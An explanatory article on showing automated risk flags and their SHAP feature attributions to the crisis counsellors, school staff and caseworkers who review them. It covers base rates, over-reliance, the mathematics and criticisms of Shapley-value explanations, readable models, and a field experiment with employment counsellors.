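# Explaining automated risk flags to the people who review them

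## Risk flags, the people who review them, and what an explanation is for

A risk flag is a model output that marks a case as high risk and sends it to a person for a decision. Crisis lines, schools, hospitals, child welfare agencies and employment offices use flags to identify people who may be close to suicide, children who may be suffering abuse or neglect, and jobseekers who may stay out of work for a long time. The person who makes the decision is the reviewer, who may be a counsellor, call screener, caseworker or clinician.

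Some systems show the reviewer only the flag or a score. Others add an explanation, either a list of the inputs that raised the score or a few sentences of reasons from a language model. The explanation is meant to show why the model flagged somebody, so that the reviewer can spot the bad flags and act with more confidence on the good ones. This works only if the explanation is true of the model, changes what the reviewer does, and changes it for the better. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

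### From a score to a decision

The model takes in whatever the operator holds on a case, such as the text of a conversation or an administrative record, and returns a number. The operator picks a threshold, and cases that score above it go to a reviewer. The threshold is a policy choice because a lower one catches more of the people at risk but also flags more people who are not. The reviewer looks at the case, often with information the model wasn't given, and either acts on the flag or rejects it.

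An operator can also use the score to order a queue instead of setting a threshold. According to Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the US non-profit may use automated processes to set the order in which texters reach a volunteer crisis counsellor, based on how urgent their crisis is. Nobody is turned away because of their score. A false alarm makes other texters wait longer, and a miss leaves a person in danger further down the queue.

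School monitoring has more stages. Gaggle is a US company that scans what pupils write and store on school accounts. Its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes how keywords, algorithms and machine learning pick out an item. An employee then reads it with the surrounding text and throws out false positives, and a second employee grades the rest for severity. Gaggle then emails the school, or phones if the threat is immediate. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life appears to be in danger, Gaggle asks the police for a wellness check.

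According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), the company analysed nearly 6.9 billion pieces of content in the 2024–25 school year, and its staff reviewed more than 8.7 million of them and passed 482,203 incidents on to school districts. The software therefore sent staff roughly one item in 800, and if each incident corresponds to one item, staff passed on about 5.5% of those.

School officials then have to judge the alerts again. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts that the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, received over ten months. Officials there deemed almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and over 200 were false alarms from homework. If Gaggle's review ran as the company describes it, its staff had already let those alerts through. The officials may have been wrong about some pupils, but a human check after the model does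 not remove the false flags by itself.

AI chat services now run a similar process. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify in a crisis. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and the contact receives a short message, without chat details, only if the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, described much the same process for teenagers' accounts, except that the company notifies parents. For users who seem to be planning to hurt others, OpenAI has described a separate team that can ban accounts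 and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

It is hard to tell from outside which part of such a process has failed. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with longer histories. OpenAI responded that notifications start only three hours after accounts are linked, but the testers replied that some of their accounts were past that point. The Institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. This may be right, but the test cannot show whether an alert was missing because the score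 stayed under the threshold, because a reviewer rejected the flag, or because a reviewer had not yet reached it.

Crisis Text Line, Gaggle and OpenAI describe all this without mentioning whether the reviewer sees any reason for the flag. A reviewer with limited time would use an explanation to decide whether to believe the flag.

### Why most flags can be wrong, and what an explanation would have to change

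Most of the flags a reviewer receives can be false even when the model catches most high-risk conversations. In an invented example, a chat service runs a model over 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are high risk. The model flags 160 of those 200 (80%) and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800 (10%). The reviewer therefore receives 1,140 flags, of which 160 (14%) are correct.

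This model's accuracy, the usual headline figure, looks fine at 89.8% (8,980 of the 10,000 conversations classified correctly), but a model that flagged nobody would score 98%. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* claims 90.2% accuracy for an earlier triage model and 52% fewer false alarms than the system it replaced. The drop in false alarms is informative, but a counsellor can learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure about how many flags to believe.

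Real base rates can be much lower than 2%. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. The comparison is rough because the estimate counts users rather than conversations. But with 15 true cases in 10,000, the invented model would produce 12 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be right. An operator would presumably raise the threshold and accept more misses.

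Suppose the reviewer in the original example accepts 70% of true flags and 70% of false ones. Real reviewers do some sorting of their own, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. The operator then adds a persuasive explanation to every flag, and acceptance rises to 90% for both kinds. The last row of the table shows a different kind of explanation, which makes true flags more convincing and false flags less so.

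| Acceptance of true / false flags | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | Share of accepted flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70%, no explanation | 112 | 686 | 14% |
| 90% / 90%, persuasive explanation | 144 | 882 | 14% |
| 80% / 50%, discriminating explanation | 128 | 490 | 21% |

With the persuasive explanation, the reviewer acts on 32 more conversations that are truly high risk and 196 more that are not, or about six needless actions for each additional correct one. That may be worthwhile if the action is a check-in message, but six needless child abuse investigations for each additional child reached would be much harder to justify. Either way, the explanation achieved nothing that the operator couldn't have achieved by telling reviewers to accept more flags. A study that looked only at the true flags would still show an apparent improvement, with acceptance rising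 from 70% to 90%.

An explanation helps the reviewer separate true flags from false ones only if it affects their judgment of the two differently. Even then, it can't help with the 40 missed conversations, because they never reach a reviewer.

### Two kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. The best-known family of methods is SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline (a reference prediction) among the inputs. A caseworker might see a short list showing that eighteen months since the last job raises the score a lot and that holding a driving licence lowers it a little.

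A written rationale is a language model's explanation of the prediction in ordinary sentences. For a crisis line, it might read, "The texter describes a plan and has the means at hand." If the same model made the prediction, the rationale is a self-explanation. If a different model made the prediction, the model writing the rationale may have had only the case and the score to work from, in which case the rationale is a reconstruction of what the reasons could have been.

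Reviewers can put three different questions to either kind of explanation:

- Why did the model give this score?
- Why is this person at risk?
- What should I do about it?

When a texter writes at three in the morning about a goodbye letter, a feature attribution might show that the hour raised the risk score, because more high-risk conversations in the training data happened at night. This is correct about the model, but the hour is not what puts the texter in danger, and knowing that it raised the score does not help the counsellor decide what to do. Similarly, an attribution might show that a 58-year-old jobseeker's age raised her score. Her caseworker cannot change her age, and the attribution does not indicate whether a training course would help her.

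Written rationales tend to cause the opposite confusion. A sentence about a plan and available means describes the person in a clinician's terms, but readers easily take it for an account of how the model arrived at the score. The sentence can be true of the texter, and even useful, when the score came from something else.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Researchers test it by, for example, changing the inputs the explanation names and checking whether the output changes. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation. The three-in-the-morning attribution is faithful but not very plausible. A fluent paragraph about hopelessness is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score actually rose because the message was long. This second kind of explanation is more dangerous because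 it can lead a reviewer to accept a false flag, and the reviewer can't detect the problem from the text.

Over-reliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong. In the invented example, the reviewer without an explanation accepts 686 of 980 false flags, an over-reliance of 70%. Under-reliance is rejecting the model's output when it is right. The same reviewer rejects 48 of 160 true flags, an under-reliance of 30%. With the persuasive explanation, over-reliance rises to 90% and under-reliance falls to 10%. Reporting only one of these figures can make the explanation look much better or much worse than it is.

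Both measures include cases in which the reviewer would have made the same decision without the model, which is not reliance in any meaningful sense. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the advice and again afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer does this for 100 cases, making a yes-or-no judgement on each. In 20 cases the reviewer's first judgement is wrong and the advice is right, and the reviewer switches to the advice in 12 of them. Relative AI reliance is the share of such cases in which the reviewer switches, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. In another 10 cases the reviewer's first judgement is right and the advice is wrong, and the reviewer keeps the first judgement in 7 of them. Relative self-reliance is the share of such cases in which the reviewer keeps the first judgement, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Neither measure includes the remaining 70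 cases, in which the reviewer and the model agreed from the start.

A helpful explanation should raise at least one of these figures without lowering the other. But the net effect on decisions also depends on the counts behind the percentages. This reviewer gains 12 correct decisions from the advice and loses 3, a net gain of 9. A reviewer who always copied the model would gain 20 and lose 10, a net gain of 10, which is one more despite a relative self-reliance of zero. A reviewer who followed the model only when it was right would gain all 20 and lose none. When the model is right more often than the reviewer in the cases where they disagree, always copying it can produce more correct decisions than careful but imperfect judgment.

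### What counts as evidence that an explanation helps

Studies of explanations measure very different things. The weakest evidence is stated preference, where reviewers say they would like to see reasons or prefer one display to another. People can like a display that makes their decisions worse. Trust ratings, where reviewers mark on a scale how much they trust the system, are a little closer to behaviour, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. In the invented example, six flags in seven are false, so a reviewer who came to trust every flag more would be making a mistake.

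In studies of simulated decisions, participants judge written or past cases. The experimenter knows the right answers and can show different people different explanations, which makes over-reliance and under-reliance easy to count. These studies are less realistic than actual review work because wrong decisions harm nobody, the participants may not be trained reviewers, and the experimenter decides how often the model is wrong, which can be far from the rate in a working queue.

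Evidence from real decisions ranks higher than evidence from simulations because it shows what reviewers do when the consequences fall on somebody. But the right answer in real cases is often unknown. If a reviewer rejects a flag and nobody follows up, nobody learns whether it was true. Operators then use reviewers' own judgements as the standard. Crisis Text Line trained its earlier model on conversations that counsellors had rated as high risk in a survey afterwards, and the Lawrence figures are based on what school officials thought of each alert. A careful simulation can therefore be more informative than a field log about whether explanations help people catch a model's errors.

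Outcomes for the people flagged are at the top. These include suicide attempts and deaths, injuries to children, and months out of work. A better decision does not guarantee a better outcome. In an article on school surveillance that Newsday carried, the AI ethics researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warned that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention where there are too few mental health counsellors. Outcomes are also the hardest to measure, partly because the worst ones are rare and partly because acting on a flag changes what happens next. If a counsellor reaches a texter in time and the texter lives, the record looks the same as one for a false alarm. The solution is to compare groups, ideally by randomly choosing which reviewers get explanations, and then to follow the people whose cases each group handled.

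## How SHAP divides a risk score among its inputs

If a risk model simply adds up points, anyone can see what each input contributed. But most models also let inputs work in combination. For example, a past suicide attempt may raise the score a little for most people and a lot for those who have just left hospital. Part of the increase is then due to both facts together, and a feature attribution has to divide that part between them. SHAP does this with the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out a payoff that several players earn jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the inputs as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff.

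### The formula and a worked example

The share of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have this person's values and all the others have baseline values. The square bracket is therefore the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction in front of it is a weight. If the baseline values are replaced with the person's values one at a time, the weight is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The share for i is the average, over all these orders, of the change in output when i's value is replaced.

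Take an invented model with three yes/no inputs:

risk = 0.02 + 0.10A + 0.04D + 0.12AD + 0.02L

A is 1 if the person has attempted suicide before, D is 1 if they recently left hospital, and L is 1 if they live alone. The term 0.12AD counts only when A and D are both 1. A person with all three has a risk of 0.30, and a baseline person with none has a risk of 0.02, so SHAP has 0.28 to divide. For A, the calculation looks like this:

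| Inputs that come before A | Weight | Change in risk when A joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| D | 1/6 | 0.22 |
| L | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| D and L | 1/3 | 0.22 |

A's share is the weighted average, 0.16. D adds 0.04 if it comes before A and 0.16 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so D's share is 0.10. L always adds 0.02. The three shares sum to 0.28, as they should. A and D are each credited with the amount they add alone, plus half of the extra 0.12 that they add only when both are present.

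A fact's share is not how much the risk would fall if that fact alone were different. Without the past attempt, and with nothing else changed, this person's risk would be 0.08, a drop of 0.22 rather than 0.16. Without the recent discharge, it would drop by 0.16 rather than 0.10. These drops, with 0.02 for living alone, sum to 0.40, which is more than the whole gap, because removing either the past attempt or the discharge also removes the joint 0.12. SHAP's shares must sum to the gap, so they cannot all equal these drops.

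Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares and the baseline prediction sum to the model's output. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets no share. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share cannot fall. Developers often choose SHAP because of this theorem, but the theorem applies only after somebody has decided what counts as one input, what the baseline is and how to fill in missing values. Each of these decisions can reorder the list a reviewer sees.

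### The same predictions with a different list

Suppose the hospital and the crisis line each record past suicide attempts, and the developer feeds both columns to the model. The columns always agree, and each gets half of A's weight, including half of the joint term. Every real person's prediction stays the same, but each copy of A now has a share of 0.08, while D still has 0.10 and L has 0.02. Recent discharge is now at the top of the list, so a reviewer who reads only the first line will see a different reason for the same score.

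Exact copies are rare in practice, but near-copies are common. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) predicted long-term unemployment from 57 inputs in Swiss administrative records. They include the number of jobs a person is looking for, the number of those they have experience in, and separate entries for spoken and written French. An operator can add the shares of related inputs together before displaying them, which restores A to 0.16 in the invented model, but someone has to identify which inputs are related.

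The baseline matters just as much. We can return to the original model, with one column for A, and compare the same person with a baseline person who has a past attempt but neither of the other two risk factors. The baseline risk is now 0.12, which leaves 0.18 to divide. D gets 0.16 and L gets 0.02. A gets nothing because the two people don't differ on it, even though removing the past attempt would lower this person's score by 0.22.

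Both lists are correct. The original list explains why this person scores higher than somebody with no risk factors, and the new one explains why they score higher than somebody else who has attempted suicide. On a ward where every patient has a past attempt, the new list is probably the useful one.

Most tools use the average prediction over a background sample, often the training data, as the baseline instead of a single person. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that there may be nobody with the average prediction. In the invented model, for example, no combination of answers gives a risk of 0.10. People usually ask for an explanation because something differed from what they expected. An employment counsellor compares a jobseeker with the others on their caseload, and has no reason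 to know the average prediction in a training set.

### Filling in the missing inputs

Calculating v(S) requires the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the tool has to fill in the rest. If the baseline is a single person, the tool copies that person's values. If it is a background sample, the tool can either draw the missing values from anyone in the sample, regardless of the known inputs, or draw them conditionally, using only values consistent with the known ones.

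The choice can determine whether an input appears on the list. In a second invented model, risk is 0.20A, and recent discharge (D) plays no part. Half of the population has a past attempt (A), half has a recent discharge, and 80% of those with a recent discharge also have a past attempt. The average prediction is 0.10, and a person with both has a risk of 0.20. With independent filling, A gets 0.10 and D gets zero. With conditional filling, knowing only about the discharge raises the expected risk from 0.10 to 0.16, because most people with a recent discharge have also attempted suicide. D then gets 0.03 and A gets 0.07.

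Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether D should get any credit. Adler and colleagues think it should, because an attribution that includes indirect influence can expose a stand-in for a protected trait, such as a postcode that tracks race. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit an input the model ignores. An auditor looking for discrimination may well want indirect influence included, but a reviewer who wants to know what the model calculated needs a list that credits only the inputs the model uses.

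Independent filling can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, yet that output is included in the average that produces the share. Conditional filling avoids this but requires somebody to model how all the inputs relate to one another, and d inputs form 2^d groups to model.

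Conditional filling does not solve the problem of duplicate columns either. Kumar and colleagues work through a case with one duplicated input, and their formulas apply directly to the first invented model. If the tool keeps the two copies of A consistent, D comes before both of them in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.04, and after at least one of them in two-thirds, where it adds 0.16. D's share rises to 0.12, and each copy of A gets 0.07. The copies add up to 0.14, not the original 0.16, so the duplicate column has shifted credit from A to D even though it contains no new information.

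Two tools called SHAP can differ on this point. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling, but their Kernel SHAP method, which can explain any kind of model, simplifies the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent.

### Linear models, tree models and text

For a linear model with independent filling, the formula reduces to something anyone can check by hand. The model is a constant plus each input times its coefficient, so a missing input enters at its average. When input i joins a group, the model swaps the coefficient times the average for the coefficient times the person's value, and nothing else changes. The change is the same in every order, which makes averaging over orders unnecessary:

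$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

An input's share is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, with the subtraction done first. If each month since the last job adds 0.01 to the risk and the average is 8 months, a jobseeker with 18 months gets a share of 0.10, and one with 3 months gets −0.05. A jobseeker with exactly 8 months gets zero, however large the coefficient is.

Other models need far more computation. With Räz's 57 inputs there are 2^57 groups, or about 144 quadrillion. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the groups and fits a weighted regression to the results, so its shares vary somewhat from one run to the next. *Explainable AI for Trees*, the 2019 paper that introduced a fast exact method for tree models, estimates that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable shares for a kidney disease dataset with 333 inputs.

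A decision tree is a series of questions ("More than 12 months since the last job?") that ends in a leaf holding a number. Popular risk models add up hundreds of such trees. Trees are easier to handle because a missing input matters only at questions about that input. At such a question, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It goes down each tree once, rather than once per group of inputs, and tracks what proportion of all the groups would reach each leaf. It tracks each group size separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. It then adds the shares from all the trees.

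The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. Räz's best-performing model has 500 trees that are at most six questions deep, with at most 64 leaves each, which comes to a little over a million steps per person. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents an even faster algorithm. The results are exact in that they contain no sampling error, but they still depend on the choice of filling method and baseline. In a classifier, the trees usually add up to a log-odds score rather than a probability, and the shares are then in log-odds too.

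To apply SHAP to text, a tool treats each word as an input that is either present or absent. Lundberg and Lee describe a version for models that work from word counts, in which a present word keeps its count and an absent word gets zero. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) gives an example from a model that sorts documents by topic. The word that contributed most to the "miscellaneous" category was "different", and a reader learns very little from that.

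Words also change each other's meaning, and the even split can then mislead. Suppose a texter writes "I will not hurt myself tonight", and a model gives the message a risk of 0.06. Without "not" the risk is 0.42, and without "hurt" it is 0.02, whether or not "not" is there. If the tool treats only these two words as inputs, "hurt" gets 0.22 and "not" gets −0.18. A display that highlights the words that raised the score would show the counsellor "hurt" as a strong warning sign, even though the model gave the message a risk of only 0.06. The tool's designer also decides whether the inputs are words, phrases or whole messages. If a texter mentions the same fear five times and each mention is an input, the fear can drop down the list, as the duplicated column did.

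### The mathematical criticisms

Kumar and colleagues also object that the even split can be uninformative for models that multiply their inputs, though it seems reasonable for models that mostly add them. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, whatever its value. For example, with two inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets 5.

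Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people understand what SHAP output represents. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood it but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the impossible people created by filling in inputs independently. LIME is an older method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs for artificial cases near the real one. The researchers built one classifier that judged defendants by race alone and another that used only a meaningless made-up column. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that SHAP and LIME generate. The combined model used race for real records and the made-up column for artificial ones.

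They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, holding back a tenth for the test. Race was no longer the top-ranked input in the LIME explanations for all the held-back defendants and in the SHAP explanations for 84% of them. The disguise also changed some predictions, and the version built to fool SHAP matched the racist classifier's predictions for only 91% of the defendants. An agency that buys a model from a vendor still can't rely on SHAP to prove that the model ignores race. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. An agency that built its own model honestly has little reason to worry about the attack, but the model's outputs for impossible people still affect its SHAP lists.

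*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a bad actor. It examines whether a user can work out from the shares how the model would respond to a small change in one input. The result covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's function.

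Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the risk rises with an input or that it falls. Someone who guesses at random, saying "rises" 70% of the time, will be right in 70% of the rising cases and 30% of the falling ones, and for any such guesser the two rates sum to 100%. The researchers prove that, for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading SHAP's shares is guaranteed to do better than this, because the shares depend partly on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the person in question. Two models can behave identically near that person but differently at the baseline, and so produce different shares.

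An input can be above average and have a positive share even when raising it would lower the score. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one input, x. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the average score is zero. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the share of x is 2. This is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it.

The theorem describes the worst case across a class of models, so SHAP may be much more reliable on a particular agency's model. The theorem also assumes inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't cover yes/no inputs. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. And in the invented model, a yes/no input had a share of zero even though removing it would cut the risk by 0.22.

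Their remedy is to skip the attribution, change the input and run the model again to see how the score changes. For a reviewer with a specific question about a score, this seems clearly better than a list of shares. But the changed input must still describe a plausible person, or the problem of impossible people returns.

Other papers compare SHAP with logical rules. Suppose that a model flags anyone with a past attempt or a recent discharge, that each occurs in half of all people, independently of the other, and that the person being scored has a past attempt but no recent discharge. The past attempt guarantees the flag, so the discharge is irrelevant to it. SHAP nevertheless gives the attempt 0.375 and the absence of a discharge −0.125. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for inputs that are irrelevant in this sense,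 zero for relevant ones, or both in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends these results, showing that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that these problems arise because the formula averages over groups of inputs that should not count.

How serious this is depends on what "important" means. A reviewer who sees "no recent discharge" on a list of reasons will probably think it affected this flag, although it did not. A defender of SHAP could reply that the −0.125 is still correct information, because learning that there was no discharge makes a flag less likely if the past attempt is not yet known.

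### How defenders have responded

SHAP's defenders have mostly responded by adapting the method to particular questions. Merrick and Taly let the user choose the reference cases, which at least makes the comparison explicit. Frye and colleagues handle related inputs by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If one column merely follows from another, the original gets all the credit, which fixes the duplicate problem. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the developer knows about the causal relationships. The objection is fair, but a developer who knows that two columns record the same event should use that knowledge.

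Another response is to give shares to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this, arguing that single-input attributions fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. In the invented model, A and D together would get 0.26 and L would get 0.02. This avoids splitting the joint 0.12, and duplicating A would change nothing as long as both copies stayed in the group. The reviewer would lose some detail, but much of that detail came from the splitting rule.

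More recently, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to improve a model rather than to explain its scores to reviewers. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* describes their work on predicting falls among 245,614 patients over 50 in south-east Scotland. They began with a Cox model, a standard statistical model of the time until an event, which added up the effects of 58 inputs. They then trained a complex forest of decision trees on the same data and used SHAP to find which inputs the forest barely used, which had curved effects and which worked in combination. When they revised the Cox model to reflect these findings, its C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by how soon the event happens, rose from 0.805 to 0.815. The forest scored 0.820.

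A misleading share does little harm here because the researchers checked the improved model on patients it had not seen. A reviewer with one flag and one list of shares has no such check. The improved Cox model also contains 221 combinations of inputs, so clinicians may no longer be able to interpret it.

### Why a share is not a cause

Even a perfect attribution shows how the model used an input, not how that input affects the person's life. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), which reports a field experiment with employment counsellors, warns that a counsellor who sees "56 and over" listed as contributing to a risk score can easily conclude that being in that age group keeps people out of work.

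That might be true, but we can't tell from the share. The model learned that age and long-term unemployment go together in past records. This could be because employers discriminate against older applicants, because older workers come from shrinking industries, or because the records measure something other than difficulty in finding work. The last explanation probably applies to Räz's data, where a person counts as long-term unemployed if they receive unemployment benefits in each of the first 12 months. Räz notes that some of the patterns for age, and for months of previous contributions, are very likely due to the rules on who is eligible for benefits. A large share for age could therefore partly reflect how long the law lets somebody claim benefits.

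Similarly, a share of 0.02 for living alone does not mean that finding the person a flatmate would reduce their risk of suicide by 0.02, or at all. Living alone might increase the risk, or it might result from a divorce or an illness that does. Researchers need a trial or a careful causal study of people to find out whether a change would help. Running the model again with a different value only shows what the model would predict.

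### Models simple enough to read

Many of these problems come from explaining a complex model after the fact. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as the invented model. Its formula shows 0.10 for a past attempt, 0.04 for a recent discharge, 0.12 for having both and 0.02 for living alone. The joint effect has its own line, so nobody has to split it between the two inputs, and anyone can work out how the score would change if an answer were different.

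Räz tested how much accuracy an employment service would lose by using such a model. He compared three complex tree-based models with two readable ones, logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability. An explainable boosting machine gives each input a curve instead of a single weight and adds terms for some pairs of inputs. Users can plot and inspect each curve and pair term. Räz trained each model on one year of records and tested it on the next, with more than 160,000 jobseekers per year. He reserved the 2019 records for the final test.

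The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Assigning scores at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Model | Readable | AUC, 2018 | AUC, 2019 (final test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | No | 0.7697 | 0.7619 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.7607 | 0.7593 |
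| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.7443 | 0.7589 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.7670 | 0.7504 |
| Random forest | No | 0.7490 | 0.7435 |

In the final test, the best complex model ordered only 26 more pairs correctly out of every 10,000 than the explainable boosting machine. In 2018 the difference was 90 pairs, which is still small. The result for logistic regression is less certain, because the model nearly tied in 2019 after being the weakest in each of the four earlier years, and Räz could not explain the improvement. He also warns that some records may contain information from after the point of prediction, which would make all the models look better than they are but probably wouldn't change their order much.

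Räz's results suggest that choosing a readable model can mean losing little accuracy. The explainable boosting machine did better every year than random forests, which several employment services use. But the best model each year was a complex one, so the results don't quite support the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth.

The curves also show details that a SHAP list would hide. In one version of the model, predicted risk rises with previous income up to about 4,000 Swiss francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. A single share for income would not show which part of the curve a jobseeker was on. Räz imagines a caseworker advising somebody above 6,000 francs to lower their salary expectations, and notes that the same advice might be wrong for somebody between 4,000 and 6,000. The curve helps show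 what the model does, but the advice assumes that the curve reflects cause and effect, and neither a readable model nor SHAP can establish that.

*Explainable AI for Trees*, by SHAP's developers, makes the opposite case with a simulation that used real health records and an invented outcome. The outcome depended only on age and body mass index, and the effect of body mass index was U-shaped. A linear model could not represent the U, so it put much of its weight on irrelevant inputs that happened to follow the same pattern. A tree model used only the two correct inputs. An accurate explanation of a readable model can therefore still give a misleading picture of the people the model describes. This argument is strong against linear models but weaker against explainable boosting machines, which can represent a U-shaped effect.

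A readable model can still be complex. Räz's full version has 57 curves and 30 pair terms, and some curves had sudden spikes that an expert judged to be artefacts. He smoothed these out and also tried smaller models, with modest losses in accuracy. A version with only five main inputs still had an AUC just below 0.74. Near-duplicate inputs remain a problem, because a readable model can also spread one fact over several lines of an explanation.

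A caseworker could see exactly how the model arrived at each flag, but that doesn't make the flags correct. To catch 80% of the people who became long-term unemployed, the version with 30 main inputs would have to flag about 49% of all jobseekers. Roughly one jobseeker in five becomes long-term unemployed, so about two-thirds of those flags would be false. Räz did not test whether seeing how the model arrived at a flag would help caseworkers tell the false flags from the true ones.

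## Employment counsellors shown SHAP factors: a field experiment

A field experiment with 156 employment counsellors comes close to answering the question Räz left open, although it used SHAP to explain a complex model instead of using a readable one. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports that counsellors who saw SHAP factors rated jobseekers less accurately than those who saw only the model's rating and score. Accuracy fell most when the listed factors included college education, which the model tended to treat as a sign of higher risk and counsellors apparently took as a sign of lower risk.

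Wan and colleagues (2022), who warned counsellors against reading "56 and over" as a cause, examine confidence in the same experiment. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) also describe the experiment in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*. All three publications rest on this one experiment, so agreement among them does not count as replication.

### What the counsellors saw

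The employment service is in the European Union. Neither Wan paper names the country, but the screens are in Portuguese. People who lose their jobs must register there to receive benefits. A counsellor must rate each person's risk of long-term unemployment (twelve months or more without work) as low, medium or high. The researchers trained XGBoost, a tree model, on past records with 95 inputs, of which 89 described the jobseeker and six described the job centre. The model produced a probability, which the software converted into one of the three ratings.

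The experiment ran at six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers randomly chose three centres where the counsellors, 79 in total, would see SHAP factors along with the new model's rating and score. The 77 counsellors at the other three saw only the rating and score. Internal rules also required every counsellor to look at the rating from an older model. The counsellor then either kept the new model's rating or replaced it, and then stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

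The SHAP panel always showed six factors. For a medium rating, three had raised the risk and three had lowered it, but for a high rating, all six had raised it. A counsellor who was unsure about a high rating therefore saw only factors that supported it, even if other inputs had lowered the score.

### Working out what counsellors believed

Wan and colleagues inferred what the counsellors thought caused long-term unemployment from the control group's overrides, rather than asking them. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of strong predictors.

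The researchers used two regressions on jobseekers' characteristics to summarise the model and the counsellors. The first predicted whether the model would give a high rating, and the second predicted whether the counsellor would lower, keep or raise the model's rating. In the first, college education made a high rating somewhat more likely, with a coefficient of 0.127. In the second, it had the largest coefficients of any characteristic, 0.464 for lowering the rating and −0.389 for raising it. It was the only characteristic that clearly pointed in opposite directions in the two regressions, so the researchers treated it as the point of conflict between the model and the counsellors.

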